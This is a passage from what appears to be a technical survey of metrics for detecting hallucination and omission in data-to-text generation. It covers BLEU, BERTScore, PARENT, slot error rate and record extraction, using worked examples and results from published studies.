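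Extra references also make any text more likely to match. Novikova and colleagues call this effect "anything goes" and suggest it may be why automatic metrics worked better on BAGEL, a restaurant dataset with two references per input, than on two datasets that averaged 5.35. BAGEL differs from them in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the number of references caused the difference.

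Smoothing replaces each zero precision with a small value. One common method counts half a match for the first zero and a quarter of a match for the next. The paraphrase then scores 0.09, still far below the scores of the two hallucinations. Replacing each zero with 0.00001 instead gives a score of 0.001.

Choices like this are one reason BLEU scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) points out that a reported "BLEU score" can be any of several metrics, depending on the settings and the software. Even ignoring the full stop lowers the score of the text with "French" from 0.73 to 0.70 and raises the score of the text with the omission from 0.53 to 0.56.

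Pooling the counts over a whole test set removes most zeros, and chance differences between a system's wording and the references should partly cancel out, but consistent differences don't. Suppose every reference in a test set is worded like the one for Blue Spice. System A copies that wording but gets the cuisine wrong in every text. System B makes no mistakes but words half of its texts like the reference and half like the paraphrase. The pooled scores are 0.73 for A and 0.56 for B. The accurate RotoWire template system had the same disadvantage as B, because its wording was nothing like a sports journalist's.

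### Comparing meanings instead of words

A more ambitious remedy is to compare words by meaning. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use a neural model to turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Each token is then matched with the most similar token in the other text:

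R = average, over the reference's tokens, of the best similarity to any token in the text

P = average, over the text's tokens, of the best similarity to any token in the reference

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

"Inexpensive" can now get credit for matching "cheap", but "French" can also get credit for matching "Italian", because both are cuisines and occur in similar sentences. If both pairs had a similarity of 0.9 (an invented figure) and every other token matched perfectly, both sentences would score 0.99.

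Zhang and colleagues found this problem themselves. They ranked 560 translations from German by how close each was to its reference, with 1 as the closest, and looked at cases where the rankings disagreed most:

| Difference from the reference | Rank by people | Rank by BERTScore | Rank by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hungarian view" for "opinion in Hungary" | 23 | 96 | 465 |
| "English" for "the German language" | 558 | 131 | 313 |
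| "Tuesday" for "Monday" | 413 | 135 | 55 |

BERTScore is much better than BLEU at recognising the paraphrase but worse on the wrong language, which people ranked third from last. These extreme cases were chosen because the rankings disagreed, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

Other researchers have tested metrics by adding errors to good texts. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports that BERTScore often fails to penalise changed numbers, dates and pronouns. *MENLI* (2022) includes a case where BERTScore gives a higher score to a text with the wrong pronoun than to a valid paraphrase. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), GPT-4o added a factual error to every sentence of a set of reference summaries, and the ROUGE-L and BERTScore scores hardly fell. This was almost guaranteed for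 ROUGE-L, since the test replaced only a few words per sentence.

The most relevant test for data-to-text generation comes from Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*. They altered WebNLG references with a program that could, for example, change a year from 1990 to 1950, replace a name, drop a phrase or add unrelated text. Fifteen annotators said how much each kind of alteration should lower a score. Sai and colleagues then compared the human and automatic reactions:

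deviation = change in human score − change in metric score

For instance, BLEU falls by 0.27 when "French" replaces "Italian". If people thought the score should fall by 0.80, the deviation would be −0.53. Most of the metrics tested on data-to-text generation failed to detect added text or missing names, which are simple forms of hallucination and omission. The comparison with human judgment is approximate because the annotators judged types of alteration rather than every altered sentence.

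### How well BLEU agrees with people

By the late 2010s, researchers had also measured how closely BLEU followed human ratings. Novikova and colleagues collected 2,460 outputs from three systems that described restaurants and hotels. Three crowd workers rated each output for informativeness (whether it gave all the useful information in the data), naturalness and overall quality. The researchers compared these ratings with the scores from 21 automatic metrics, including BLEU.

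No metric reached a moderate correlation with people's ratings of individual texts. The highest correlation for any reference-based metric was 0.30, between informativeness and a version of BLEU that counts only single words, for one system on one dataset. The number of words per sentence did slightly better there, at 0.33. The metrics correctly predicted which of two outputs people had rated higher, or whether they had tied, 30.6% to 49.8% of the time, compared with 25.4% to 44.5% for random scores.

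The metrics were better at identifying very bad texts. The correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5 for outputs that people had rated as uninformative, but barely reached 0.2 for average and good ones. The metrics also ranked the systems on each dataset in the same order as people did for informativeness. This gives some support for using them to compare systems, but the evidence is only three comparisons, one between two systems on each dataset.

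*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter judged them by a standard from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a substitute for the outcome that matters, such as the amount of virus in the blood instead of how long patients live. The substitute is useful only if it reliably predicts the outcome. Reiter classed correlations of 0.85 or above as high, those from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and those below 0.70 as low.

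Only comparisons of whole machine translation systems gave mostly medium or high correlations. Correlations were poor for individual translations and, in natural language generation, for both systems and individual texts. Even for one task, translating German news into English, the correlation for systems ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 across the yearly translation competitions from 2007 to 2016. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well their texts helped people do a task, and all its correlations were low or negative.

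Reiter concluded that developers could use BLEU to discard bad ideas while building translation systems, as Papineni and colleagues had intended. He advised against using it to evaluate individual texts or other kinds of systems, or as the main evidence in a paper.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they cover systems that predate large language models. They also measured something broader than hallucination. Novikova and colleagues' crowd workers were not asked whether a text included anything that wasn't in the data, so BLEU's low correlation with their ratings doesn't show directly that it misses hallucinations.

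### When BLEU rises and support from the table falls

A more direct test is to score the same outputs once against the reference and once against the data. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) did this in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, using 500 examples from ToTTo and giving the models only the highlighted cells. They mainly studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

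The prompts contained zero, one, three, five or ten worked examples, each a table with its human-written description. A search program chose the examples whose tables were most similar to the new one. Merimi and colleagues also fine-tuned a second version of LLaDA on 5,000 ToTTo examples. To measure support from the data, they had an NLI model estimate the probability that the table entails each description, and averaged the results:

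| Examples in the prompt | LLaDA: BLEU | LLaDA: BERTScore | LLaDA: entailment | Fine-tuned: BLEU | Fine-tuned: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25 | 0.895 | 0.781 | 12.09 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 21.54 | 0.913 | 0.623 | 24.15 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 21.83 | 0.918 | 0.615 | 23.28 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 21.96 | 0.917 | 0.516 | 23.91 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 20.73 | 0.918 | 0.565 | 21.99 | 0.552 |

As the number of examples rose from zero to five, LLaDA's BLEU score nearly doubled, from 11.3 to 22.0, while entailment fell from 0.78 to 0.52. BERTScore, which compares meanings, rose along with BLEU, so it didn't reflect the drop in entailment either. Almost all the gain in BLEU came from the first example. The next four raised BLEU by only 0.42 points, while entailment fell by another 0.11.

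Anyone choosing a system by BLEU would pick the fine-tuned model with one example, which has the highest BLEU score in the study but the lowest entailment in the table. Its entailment was lower than the original LLaDA's on the same prompts, and the difference was statistically significant. Its BLEU score was higher, but that difference was not significant when Merimi and colleagues compared the scores sentence by sentence.

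BLEU and entailment agreed better when the models were very different. Given three examples, LLaDA scored well above GPT-2, GPT-Neo and a smaller diffusion model, MDLM, on both measures. Those three models had BLEU scores between 2.92 and 6.79. This fits the older finding that BLEU can identify very poor systems.

Merimi and colleagues also checked 30 outputs per model by hand, all from prompts with three examples. They sorted the errors into entity substitution (such as a wrong name), topic drift (which included text copied from the prompt) and other unsupported content:

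| Model | Faithful | Entity substitution | Topic drift | Other unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-Neo | 0% | 14% | 30% | 20% |
| LLaDA | 47% | 23% | 10% | 40% |
| LLaDA, fine-tuned | 27% | 40% | 10% | 37% |

Fine-tuning appears to have made wrong names more common, but the samples are small. The faithful outputs numbered 14 (47%) and 8 (27%) out of 30, a difference that could be chance. GPT-Neo's row in the table also adds up to only 64%, so at least a third of its outputs were neither faithful nor in any error category. LLaDA's row adds up to more than 100%, presumably because one output can contain several kinds of error.

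The absolute values of the entailment score mean little. GPT-2 averaged 0.297 on prompts with three examples, although none of its 30 checked outputs was faithful, and 0.518 with no examples, about the same as LLaDA with five. The score also doesn't penalise omissions, and a model without examples to imitate might get a high score by staying close to the table's wording or saying very little. The manual check covered only one prompt size, so it can't show how much of the fall from 0.78 to 0.52 came from additional errors. The models are also small, and Merimi and colleagues caution against applying their results to other models of either type.

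One case from the paper suggests why worked examples could raise BLEU while lowering entailment. The input gives the year 1987, the title of an Indian film and the role Sagar Alias Jacky, but no actor. In the reference, Mohanlal plays the part. With five examples in the prompt, LLaDA produced the name Sivaji Ganesan instead, and the fine-tuned version produced Suresh Rajikumar. The NLI model gave both sentences a contradiction probability above 0.999, although the input neither supports nor contradicts either name.

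If the example texts also name actors who are missing from their tables, a model learns to supply a name. The resulting sentence has the same structure as the reference and shares many of its n-grams, even if the name is wrong. A model that used only facts from the table would have to leave the actor out, which could lower its BLEU score.

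## Reference texts that go beyond the data, and the PARENT metric

The reference text for the Indian film named an actor who was not in the input. Dhingra and colleagues call such a text a divergent reference, meaning that it states things the source data do not contain. In their example from WikiBio, the infobox for Michael Dahlquist lists his name, the dates and places of his birth and death, and his occupation (drummer). The first sentence of his Wikipedia article adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm. This is true, but a system cannot get it from the infobox alone.

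A model trained on divergent references can learn to add unsupported facts, and a metric that compares generated texts with them can reward such additions. Hari, Gupta and Varma (2024), in *Curriculum Learning for Cross-Lingual Data-to-Text Generation With Noisy Data*, also call references divergent when they leave out part of the data.

### How many references diverge

Dhingra and colleagues asked three crowd workers per example whether a WikiBio reference contained only information that a reader could infer from the table. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained something extra. This percentage is approximate because the workers often disagreed about what a reader could infer (kappa = 0.30). Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues got a similar result in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021), where people rated references for 300 tables and judged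 32% to be fully factual.

Most of the words in these references are supported by their tables. For the cyclist Kian Emadi, the table gives his name and sport, and the reference adds his date of birth and the word "british". A program by Rebuffel and colleagues labelled 24% of the words in WikiBio's references as unsupported. The true share is probably higher, because the program missed about 40% of the unsupported words that people had marked, but the result still suggests that discarding every divergent reference would waste a lot of supported text.

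### What models learn from them

If Emadi's reference calls him British but his table has no nationality, a model that trains on this pair can learn that biographies usually state a nationality, but not how to find it in the table. Given a new table without a nationality, it may then supply whichever one seems likely.

Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*. They took a dataset of chart descriptions that contained no hallucinations and made a second version by inserting unsupported sentences, written by the early language model GPT-2, at random places in the descriptions. They trained the same model on each version and read 50 outputs from each. They found no hallucinations after training on the clean data and 27 after training on the altered data. The experiment shows that unsupported references can cause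 hallucination, but not how much they cause in ordinary datasets, because the inserted sentences were cruder than what a journalist or Wikipedia editor would add.

The effect also depends on the dataset. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, cleaned the E2E restaurant data by changing the records to match the texts. If a crowd worker had put a riverside café in the city centre, a script changed the record to "city centre". They also made versions in which they corrected only the additions or only the omissions. The next table shows the errors of one neural system on the original test set, as a percentage of the attributes it had to express:

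| Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 | 4.11 | 0.03 | 4.27 |
| Only additions corrected | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.00 | 3.09 |
| Only omissions corrected | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Both corrected | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Full cleaning removed 97% of the errors, but nearly all of those errors were omissions. The system rarely added anything, even when trained on the original data. The script could detect only the eight attributes in the dataset, so it would have missed an invented dish, but a manual check of 100 outputs found 22 missing facts and no added ones. The results may differ from WikiBio's because Wikipedia's additions follow a pattern. A model can easily learn to add a nationality to every biography, but it can learn little from one crowd worker's stray remark.

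Parikh and colleagues found that models still hallucinate after training on clean references. People judged 93.6% of ToTTo's edited references faithful, but only 76.2% and 73.6% of the outputs from the two best models.

Some of the remaining errors come from the input. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, examined 754 outputs from each of two fine-tuned models on ToTTo's political tables and found factual errors in 17% and 11%. In one election table, the highlighted cells included the winner, Eleanor Holmes Norton, but not her vote share of 90%. The only percentage in the input was her opponent's 7.54%, and Llama 2 wrote that Norton had won with 7.54%. It reported both results correctly when the input included her share. Repairing 210 inputs reduced the two fine-tuned models' factual errors by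 62% and 57%.

### Repairing or working around the references

The most direct remedy is to edit the references by hand, as ToTTo's annotators did. In a sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker, they cut the opening words, "After winning the German under-23 100 m title", because the table listed only international competitions. They then replaced "she" with her name and repaired the grammar. Deleting unsupported phrases changed 85% of the sentences and reduced their average length from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens. Hand editing gives good references, but it takes a lot of work for a dataset of over 120,000 examples.

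An NLI model can do part of this job automatically. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues split each training summary into sentences, had the model score how strongly the chart data entailed each one, and discarded those with low scores. With a system trained on the filtered summaries, the number of outputs with hallucinations fell from 18 to 4 out of 50. But the filter handled 31 of 100 summaries incorrectly, and 28% of the new system's outputs were a single sentence long.

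Discarding whole examples is riskier. In *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020), Filippova trained a model on only the cleanest fifth of WikiBio, and its BLEU score fell from 41.0 to 31.9. Its recall of facts fell too. She got better results by keeping every example and tagging each input with the amount of unsupported text in its reference. When generating new texts, the model always received the tag for the cleanest group. People rated 76% of the outputs from the better version as faithful, compared with 51% for the same model without tags.

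A single tag for a whole sentence is imprecise, because most divergent sentences are partly right. Rebuffel and colleagues therefore labelled individual words. Their model has three parallel components, for content, hallucination and fluency. During training, the fluency component is always active, while the content component is active only for words the data supports and the hallucination component only for unsupported words. The word "british" in Emadi's biography therefore mainly trains the hallucination component. When the model generates new texts, the developer gives that component a low weight.

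People rated 76.6% of this model's biographies as factual, compared with 55.0% for the system with the highest BLEU score. A simpler model, trained on references with the unsupported words removed, reached 86.1%. However, its texts covered fewer facts and were less fluent.

Hari and colleagues instead started training on all the examples and gradually dropped those whose texts fit the data worst. In human evaluations covering English, Hindi and Telugu, faithfulness rose by 14 percentage points on one dataset and 6 on another.

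### How PARENT is computed

Better training doesn't help an evaluator whose test set still contains divergent references. Dhingra and colleagues developed PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) for this situation. It is meant to correct BLEU's reliance on the reference by comparing a text with both the reference and the data.

**Entailment probability.** For each n-gram g, PARENT estimates the probability w(g) that the table supports it. The simpler of two methods, the word-overlap model, counts how many of its words occur anywhere in the table, either as a value or as the name of an attribute:

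w(g) = words of g that occur in the table / all words of g

For the Blue Spice record, "Italian restaurant" gets 1, "French restaurant" gets ½ and "a cheap" gets 0. The other method, the co-occurrence model, can also give credit to words that aren't in the table. It uses the training data to estimate how likely each word is to appear in a text when a particular word is in the table. It takes the highest of these probabilities for each word, then the geometric mean over the n-gram:

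w(g) = (Pr(g₁) × … × Pr(gₙ))^(1/n), where Pr(gⱼ) = the highest Pr(gⱼ given v) for any table word v

The word "cheap" now gets some credit if it often occurs in descriptions of restaurants with a low price. Neither method tests logical entailment, because neither takes into account which fact the words express.

**Entailed precision.** Like BLEU, PARENT goes through the n-grams of the generated text for each length from 1 to 4. An n-gram that is in the reference earns 1 point. Any other n-gram earns w(g), where BLEU would give it nothing:

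Eₚⁿ = total points / number of n-grams of length n in the text

Eₚ = (Eₚ¹ × Eₚ² × Eₚ³ × Eₚ⁴)^(1/4)

As in BLEU, repeated n-grams match only as often as they occur in the reference.

**Recall against the reference.** This is the share of the reference's n-grams that the text contains, but each n-gram counts only as much as the table supports it:

Eᵣⁿ(R) = sum of w(g) for reference n-grams found in the text / sum of w(g) for all reference n-grams

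Eᵣ(R) is the geometric mean over the four n-gram lengths. "Silkworm" has a weight of 0 in Dahlquist's reference, so Eᵣ(R) does not penalize a text for leaving it out.

**Recall against the table.** For each of the K values in the table, PARENT makes the same calculation as ROUGE-L. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the value and the text, and divides its length by that of the value:

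Eᵣ(T) = (1/K) × sum over all values of LCS(value, text) / length of value

This rewards a text for including information that the reference writer left out.

**Combining the scores.** A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the table counts in the overall recall:

Eᵣ = Eᵣ(R)^(1−λ) × Eᵣ(T)^λ

PARENT = 2 × Eₚ × Eᵣ / (Eₚ + Eᵣ)

Researchers with human ratings can choose the λ that best fits those ratings. Otherwise, the default sets 1 − λ to the reference's recall against the table, so PARENT relies more on references that cover more of the table. λ averages 0.6 in WikiBio but is often 0 in WebNLG, where many references mention every value in the table. A λ of 0 removes table recall from the score.

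With the same reference as before, a system might describe Blue Spice as "a cheap French restaurant in the riverside area". Under the word-overlap model, "French" scores 0 as a single word, but "French restaurant" scores 0.5, and the overall precision is 0.79. Recall against the reference is 0.68. Recall against the table is 3/5, because the text contains the name, type and area but neither "Italian" nor "low". The reference contains four of the five values (it has "cheap" instead of "low"), so λ is 0.2 and the combined recall is 0.67. The final score is 0.72.

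### The drummer's three biographies

PARENT is more useful when the reference diverges. Dhingra and colleagues wrote three versions of Dahlquist's biography, all beginning with his name and dates:

| What the text adds | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a drummer in "the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

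BLEU prefers the invented band because that sentence keeps the structure of the reference, down to the words "in the" and "band".

PARENT reverses the order. It gives credit for "Washington", which is in the table, but not for "California", "Grateful" or "Dead", which are in neither the table nor the reference. The text with the birthplace also has higher table recall, and it loses little by omitting the real band. The penalty for the invention is still small. The text that stops after "drummer" scores only 0.06 higher than the one with the wrong band, because most of the words in both are correct.

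### How well PARENT agrees with people

To test the metric, Dhingra and colleagues generated biographies for 1,100 WikiBio tables with 16 models. Around 500 crowd workers made 8,800 pairwise comparisons, each time choosing the better summary of the table. The researchers asked them to consider naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness, and to penalize a text for any information that was not in the table, even if it was true. The workers preferred the outputs of the best neural model to the Wikipedia references.

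The researchers converted these choices into one score per model and measured its correlation with each metric. They did this separately for four very different systems, including a template, and for 13 versions of the best neural model with different settings:

| Metric | Four different systems | 13 versions of one system |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 |
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 |
| BLEU with table values as extra references | 0.688 | 0.587 |
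| PARENT, co-occurrence | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| PARENT, word overlap | 0.912 | 0.763 |
| PARENT, word overlap, with λ tuned | 0.982 | 0.844 |

A developer who chose settings by ROUGE would have tended to pick the worse ones. PARENT did much better than BLEU on both groups, and most of the improvement depends on using the table. Without the entailment probabilities, the average correlation of PARENT's word-overlap version fell from 0.838 to 0.168, and without table recall it fell to 0.328.

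The first column covers only four systems, so its high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The last row also somewhat overstates PARENT's agreement with people, because the researchers tuned λ on the same human judgments they used for the test. The later paper *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which uses PARENT as a training reward, quotes the tuned average, a correlation of 0.913 against 0.478 for BLEU. With the default λ, PARENT's average is 0.838.

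Dhingra and colleagues also varied the share of divergent references in the test set. PARENT's correlations stayed high, while BLEU's changed a lot. Among the 13 similar versions, BLEU did worst when the table fully supported every reference. Those references tended to leave out much of the table's content, so BLEU penalised systems for including more.

WebNLG offers a test with better references, since crowd workers wrote them from the data. These are the correlations with human ratings of nine systems from the 2017 challenge. "Semantics" means agreement between the text and the triples:

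| Metric | Grammar | Fluency | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.858 | 0.811 | 0.775 |
| CIDEr | 0.804 | 0.753 | 0.860 |
| PARENT, co-occurrence | 0.851 | 0.809 | 0.877 |

PARENT beats BLEU on semantics and is about equal on the other two. On semantics, it is only very slightly better than CIDEr, which doesn't use the data. That makes sense if most of PARENT's benefit comes from ignoring reference content that the data doesn't support, because these references contain little of it.

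These figures are all for whole systems. For individual pairs of WikiBio texts, BLEU agreed with the crowd worker's choice 55.6% of the time, and the two versions of PARENT agreed 59.8% and 60.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the differences between texts were often subtle and only one worker judged each pair. Even so, PARENT would be a poor tool for finding the faulty texts in a system's output.

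### What PARENT still misses

PARENT checks whether words are in the table, but not whether the text puts them together correctly. Suppose the data for a basketball game contain four values:

```
home team: Rockets
home points: 108
visiting team: Celtics
visiting points: 94
```

Suppose a system writes "The Rockets scored 94 points and the Celtics scored 108 points", which makes the wrong team the winner. Table recall is still 1, because all four values are in the text. An n-gram made only of table words, such as "108 points", also keeps full precision whichever team it describes. The score can fall only if the text overlaps less with the reference.

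If the reference is the same sentence with the game scores the right way round, the incorrect text gets 0.66 on PARENT and 0.60 on BLEU. PARENT is more lenient here because it gives partial credit to the mismatched n-grams. If the reference doesn't mention the game scores (for example, "The Rockets won at home"), PARENT gives the correct and incorrect texts the same score, and so does BLEU.

Removing the reference makes this problem worse. *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (2020) introduces the variant PARENT-T, which calculates precision and recall from the table alone. PARENT-T solves the problem of divergent references, but it cannot distinguish the two basketball reports, since they contain the same table words in the same positions relative to the rest of the text.

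Rewording is the other main weakness. Under word overlap, "inexpensive" earns nothing for a price listed as "low". These are the word-overlap scores for the four descriptions of Blue Spice from the discussion of BLEU, with two more versions of the reference sentence:

| Text | BLEU | Entailed precision | Reference recall | Table recall | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French" for "Italian" | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
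| "vegetarian" added | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| Area left out | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| "serves inexpensive Italian food by the river" | 0 | 0.43 | 0.002 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| "inexpensive" for "cheap" | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| "low" for "cheap" | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.88 |

PARENT ranks the first four texts in the same order as BLEU, with the two hallucinations at the top and the correct paraphrase last. It improves on BLEU in one respect, by scoring "inexpensive" higher than "French". But the awkward "a low Italian restaurant" scores higher than both because it copies a word from the record, and the invented "vegetarian" still scores slightly higher than the correct synonym.

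The paraphrase scores close to zero for the same reason as with BLEU, and PARENT's smoothing, which replaces a zero with 0.00001, hardly helps. BLEU pools its counts over the test set, but PARENT scores each text separately and averages the scores, so every text like this one lowers the average. The co-occurrence model could raise the paraphrase's precision, but both kinds of recall would still depend on exact words. Extra references would help if one of them used similar wording, since PARENT keeps the best score.

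Dhingra and colleagues mention that embeddings could replace exact matching in tasks with a lot of paraphrasing, but they don't pursue the idea. Embeddings might introduce BERTScore's problem with similar words such as "French" and "Italian".

PARENT also gives full precision to anything in the reference, even if the table doesn't support it. Dhingra and colleagues considered this safe because a system is very unlikely to produce "Silkworm" by chance. That assumption is reasonable for a band's name, but less so for a nationality. A model trained on thousands of biographies could easily guess that Emadi is British, and PARENT would then count the guess as correct. The assumption is also weaker for language models whose training data include Wikipedia, because they may have memorized the band's name.

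### Later tests of PARENT

Fillippova raised both objections, paraphrases and unsupported matches, and recommended human evaluation for systems with similar scores. Her own results show why. People rated the outputs of five WikiBio systems on 200 tables:

| System | BLEU | PARENT | PARENT's precision alone | Faithful, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system with the best BLEU score | 45.4 | 52.8 | 74.0 | 41% |
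| Plain neural model | 41.0 | 51.8 | 75.9 | 51% |
| Neural model with tags from a language model | 36.1 | 50.9 | 78.5 | 66% |
| System from *Sticking to the Facts* | 38.1 | 51.4 | 79.5 | 68% |
| Neural model with tags from word overlap | 36.5 | 51.7 | 79.5 | 76% |

The least faithful system has the highest PARENT score because the score combines precision with recall, and that system covered the most facts. A high PARENT score can therefore mean that a text is informative rather than accurate. Precision alone ranks the systems in the same order as people do, apart from a tie at the top.

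The evaluation by Rebuffel and colleagues shows the same pattern. The system with 55.0% factual biographies scored 54.7 on PARENT, while the one with 86.1% scored 53.3. Precision alone ranked the more factual system higher. Reporting precision and recall separately would be sensible.

Precision is also flawed, because a system can raise it by copying from the table. Rebuffel and colleagues also trained models on ToTTo's original, unedited sentences. Their version of Filippova's tagged model had a precision of 77.6, compared with 50.4 for their own word-level model. But people rated only 32.4% of the tagged model's texts as fully factual, against 55.9% for the word-level model, which is the opposite of the order precision gave. The tagged model often strung table words together without forming a sentence, as in "Output voltage range 1.25 - 37 - 37." The sample was probably small, since all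 the human percentages in this comparison are close to multiples of 1/34.

*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) compared metrics with human ratings of individual texts. On WebNLG, the correlation with ratings of meaning was 0.64 for PARENT and 0.51 for BLEU. On WikiBio, the correlations were only 0.095 and 0.081, and neither was statistically significant. Dhingra and colleagues had reported 0.912 for PARENT on WikiBio, but ranking individual texts is much harder than ranking whole systems, and two of the three WikiBio systems in the later test were among the best of their time.

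PARENT also did poorly on *TaTa* (2022), a dataset of health and population tables in nine languages, eight of them spoken in Africa. Gehrmann, Ruder and colleagues asked people whether each text was understandable and whether the table supported everything in it. None of the standard metrics they could test on individual texts correlated above 0.16 with these judgments. They could compare PARENT only on whole systems, where it did similarly poorly. More than 75% of the supported sentences involved comparing or combining several cells. For instance, one table lists home ownership as 18% for women and 40% for men, and a reference concludes that men are more than twice as likely to own a home. The words "more than twice" aren't in the table, so counting table words can't confirm the claim or detect the error if a system says women are more than twice as likely to own one.

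PARENT never became as common as BLEU. Osuji and colleagues found it in nine of their 90 papers and PARENT-T in one. It is still used for some narrower jobs. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026), a language model turns structured reports of software bugs into ordinary prose, and a score based on PARENT's entailed precision filters out unreliable texts. This can catch a text that introduces many new words, but it is less likely to catch one that swaps a program's expected and actual behaviour, because all the words would still come from the original report.

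## Metrics that check the text against the data

PARENT checks whether the data's words appear in the text, so it can miss the error when a report swaps two basketball teams' scores. Other metrics compare facts instead of words, and most of them need no reference text. Data and prose have different forms, so these metrics first have to make them comparable. They can turn the text into data, turn the data into sentences, answer the same question from each, or turn a claim into a program that runs on the data. A mistake in this step can make a correct text look wrong or hide a real error.

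### Slot error rate

A slot is one attribute in the input, such as food or area. The slot error rate (SER) compares the number of mistakes in the text with the number of slots in the input:

SER = (added slots + missing slots + wrong values) / slots in the input

Developers of dialogue systems were early users of slot error rate. *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2015) reports it alongside BLEU for a system that gives information about venues in San Francisco.

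The Blue Spice record has four slots besides the name. "Blue Spice is a cheap French restaurant in the riverside area" has one wrong value, so its SER is 1/4. Leaving out the area instead would give the same score. SER counts a wrong value once, whereas Dušek and Kasner's two entailment tests label it as both a hallucination and an omission.

To count the mistakes, a program has to recognise each value in the text. Usually a programmer writes a list of patterns for each one, such as these invented examples:

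```
type = restaurant:   "restaurant" or "place to eat"
food = Italian:      "Italian"
price = low:         "cheap" or "inexpensive"
area = riverside:    "riverside" or "by the river"
```

With these patterns, "Blue Spice serves inexpensive Italian food by the river" has an SER of 0.25, because nothing in it matches "restaurant". If the programmer had left "by the river" out of the patterns, the same text would score 0.5. The description with the invented word "vegetarian" scores a perfect 0, because no slot covers that word.

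Dušek and colleagues wrote a script of this kind to clean the E2E restaurant data and tuned its patterns on 500 examples. They then checked 200 human-written references by hand and found that the script had misread 39. For example, it found no price in "a price range of £20". But it made only two mistakes in 400 outputs from versions of one neural system, because such systems tend to repeat common phrases that the patterns cover. This suggests that SER is reliable for systems with predictable wording, but that a system with more varied wording could look less accurate than it is.

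Human judgments don't always settle which texts are wrong. In the E2E challenge, Dušek and colleagues compared pattern matching with ratings from crowd workers. For TUDA, a system with handwritten templates, pattern matching found no errors, while the crowd workers accepted only 74% of the texts and found added information in 19%. Dušek and Kasner consider the crowd workers' judgments unreliable because they overestimated the number of errors. But pattern matching can also miss errors, since it doesn't check anything outside its slots.

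A script that only searches for values can also miss swapped names. One E2E record describes Cotto, a coffee shop near The Portland Arms. The sentence "The Portland Arms is a coffee shop near Cotto" contains both names and the right type of venue, so a simple search finds no error. The larger practical problem is that someone has to write the script by hand. This is manageable for E2E's eight attributes, but Dušek and Kasner consider it workable only in such limited domains.

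### Extracting records from the text

For basketball summaries, Wiseman and colleagues replaced handwritten patterns with a trained extraction model. For each name and value that occur in the same sentence, a neural classifier predicts how they are related, for example by points or rebounds, or that they are unrelated. From "The Rockets scored 94 points" it should extract the record (Rockets, points, 94). The program labeled the training examples automatically by looking up each pair in the box score and using the matching statistic as the label.

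They calculate three scores from the extracted records:

- **Relation generation** is the share of records extracted from the text that are also in the box score, along with the number of such records.
- **Content selection** compares the records extracted from the text with those extracted from the human-written reference. Precision is the share of the text's records that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's records that are in the text.
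- **Content ordering** measures how closely the order of the text's records follows the order in the reference.

Relation generation measures hallucination. Content selection recall measures omission, but the facts it counts as required are the ones a single journalist chose to include. Content selection precision is easy to misread as a measure of hallucination, but it also falls when a text reports a true statistic that the journalist left out. Content ordering measures neither error.

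Relation generation can catch a mistake that PARENT misses. If the Rockets beat the Celtics 108–94 and the text reverses the scores, the extractor should produce (Rockets, points, 94) and (Celtics, points, 108). Neither record is in the data, so the precision is 0.

The template system for RotoWire shows why content selection needs both precision and recall. It expressed about 50 correct records per summary and covered 65% of the journalists' records, while the best neural model expressed 13 and covered 27%. But only 18.5% of the template system's records also appeared in the journalist's summary. It listed the same statistics for the six top scorers in every game, so it included much of what a journalist might mention, along with many records a journalist would leave out.

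An extraction mistake makes the score wrong. Suppose a summary correctly says "Goran Dragic scored less than Tyler Johnson, who had 27 points". If the classifier links the 27 points to Dragic, the metric wrongly counts a hallucination.

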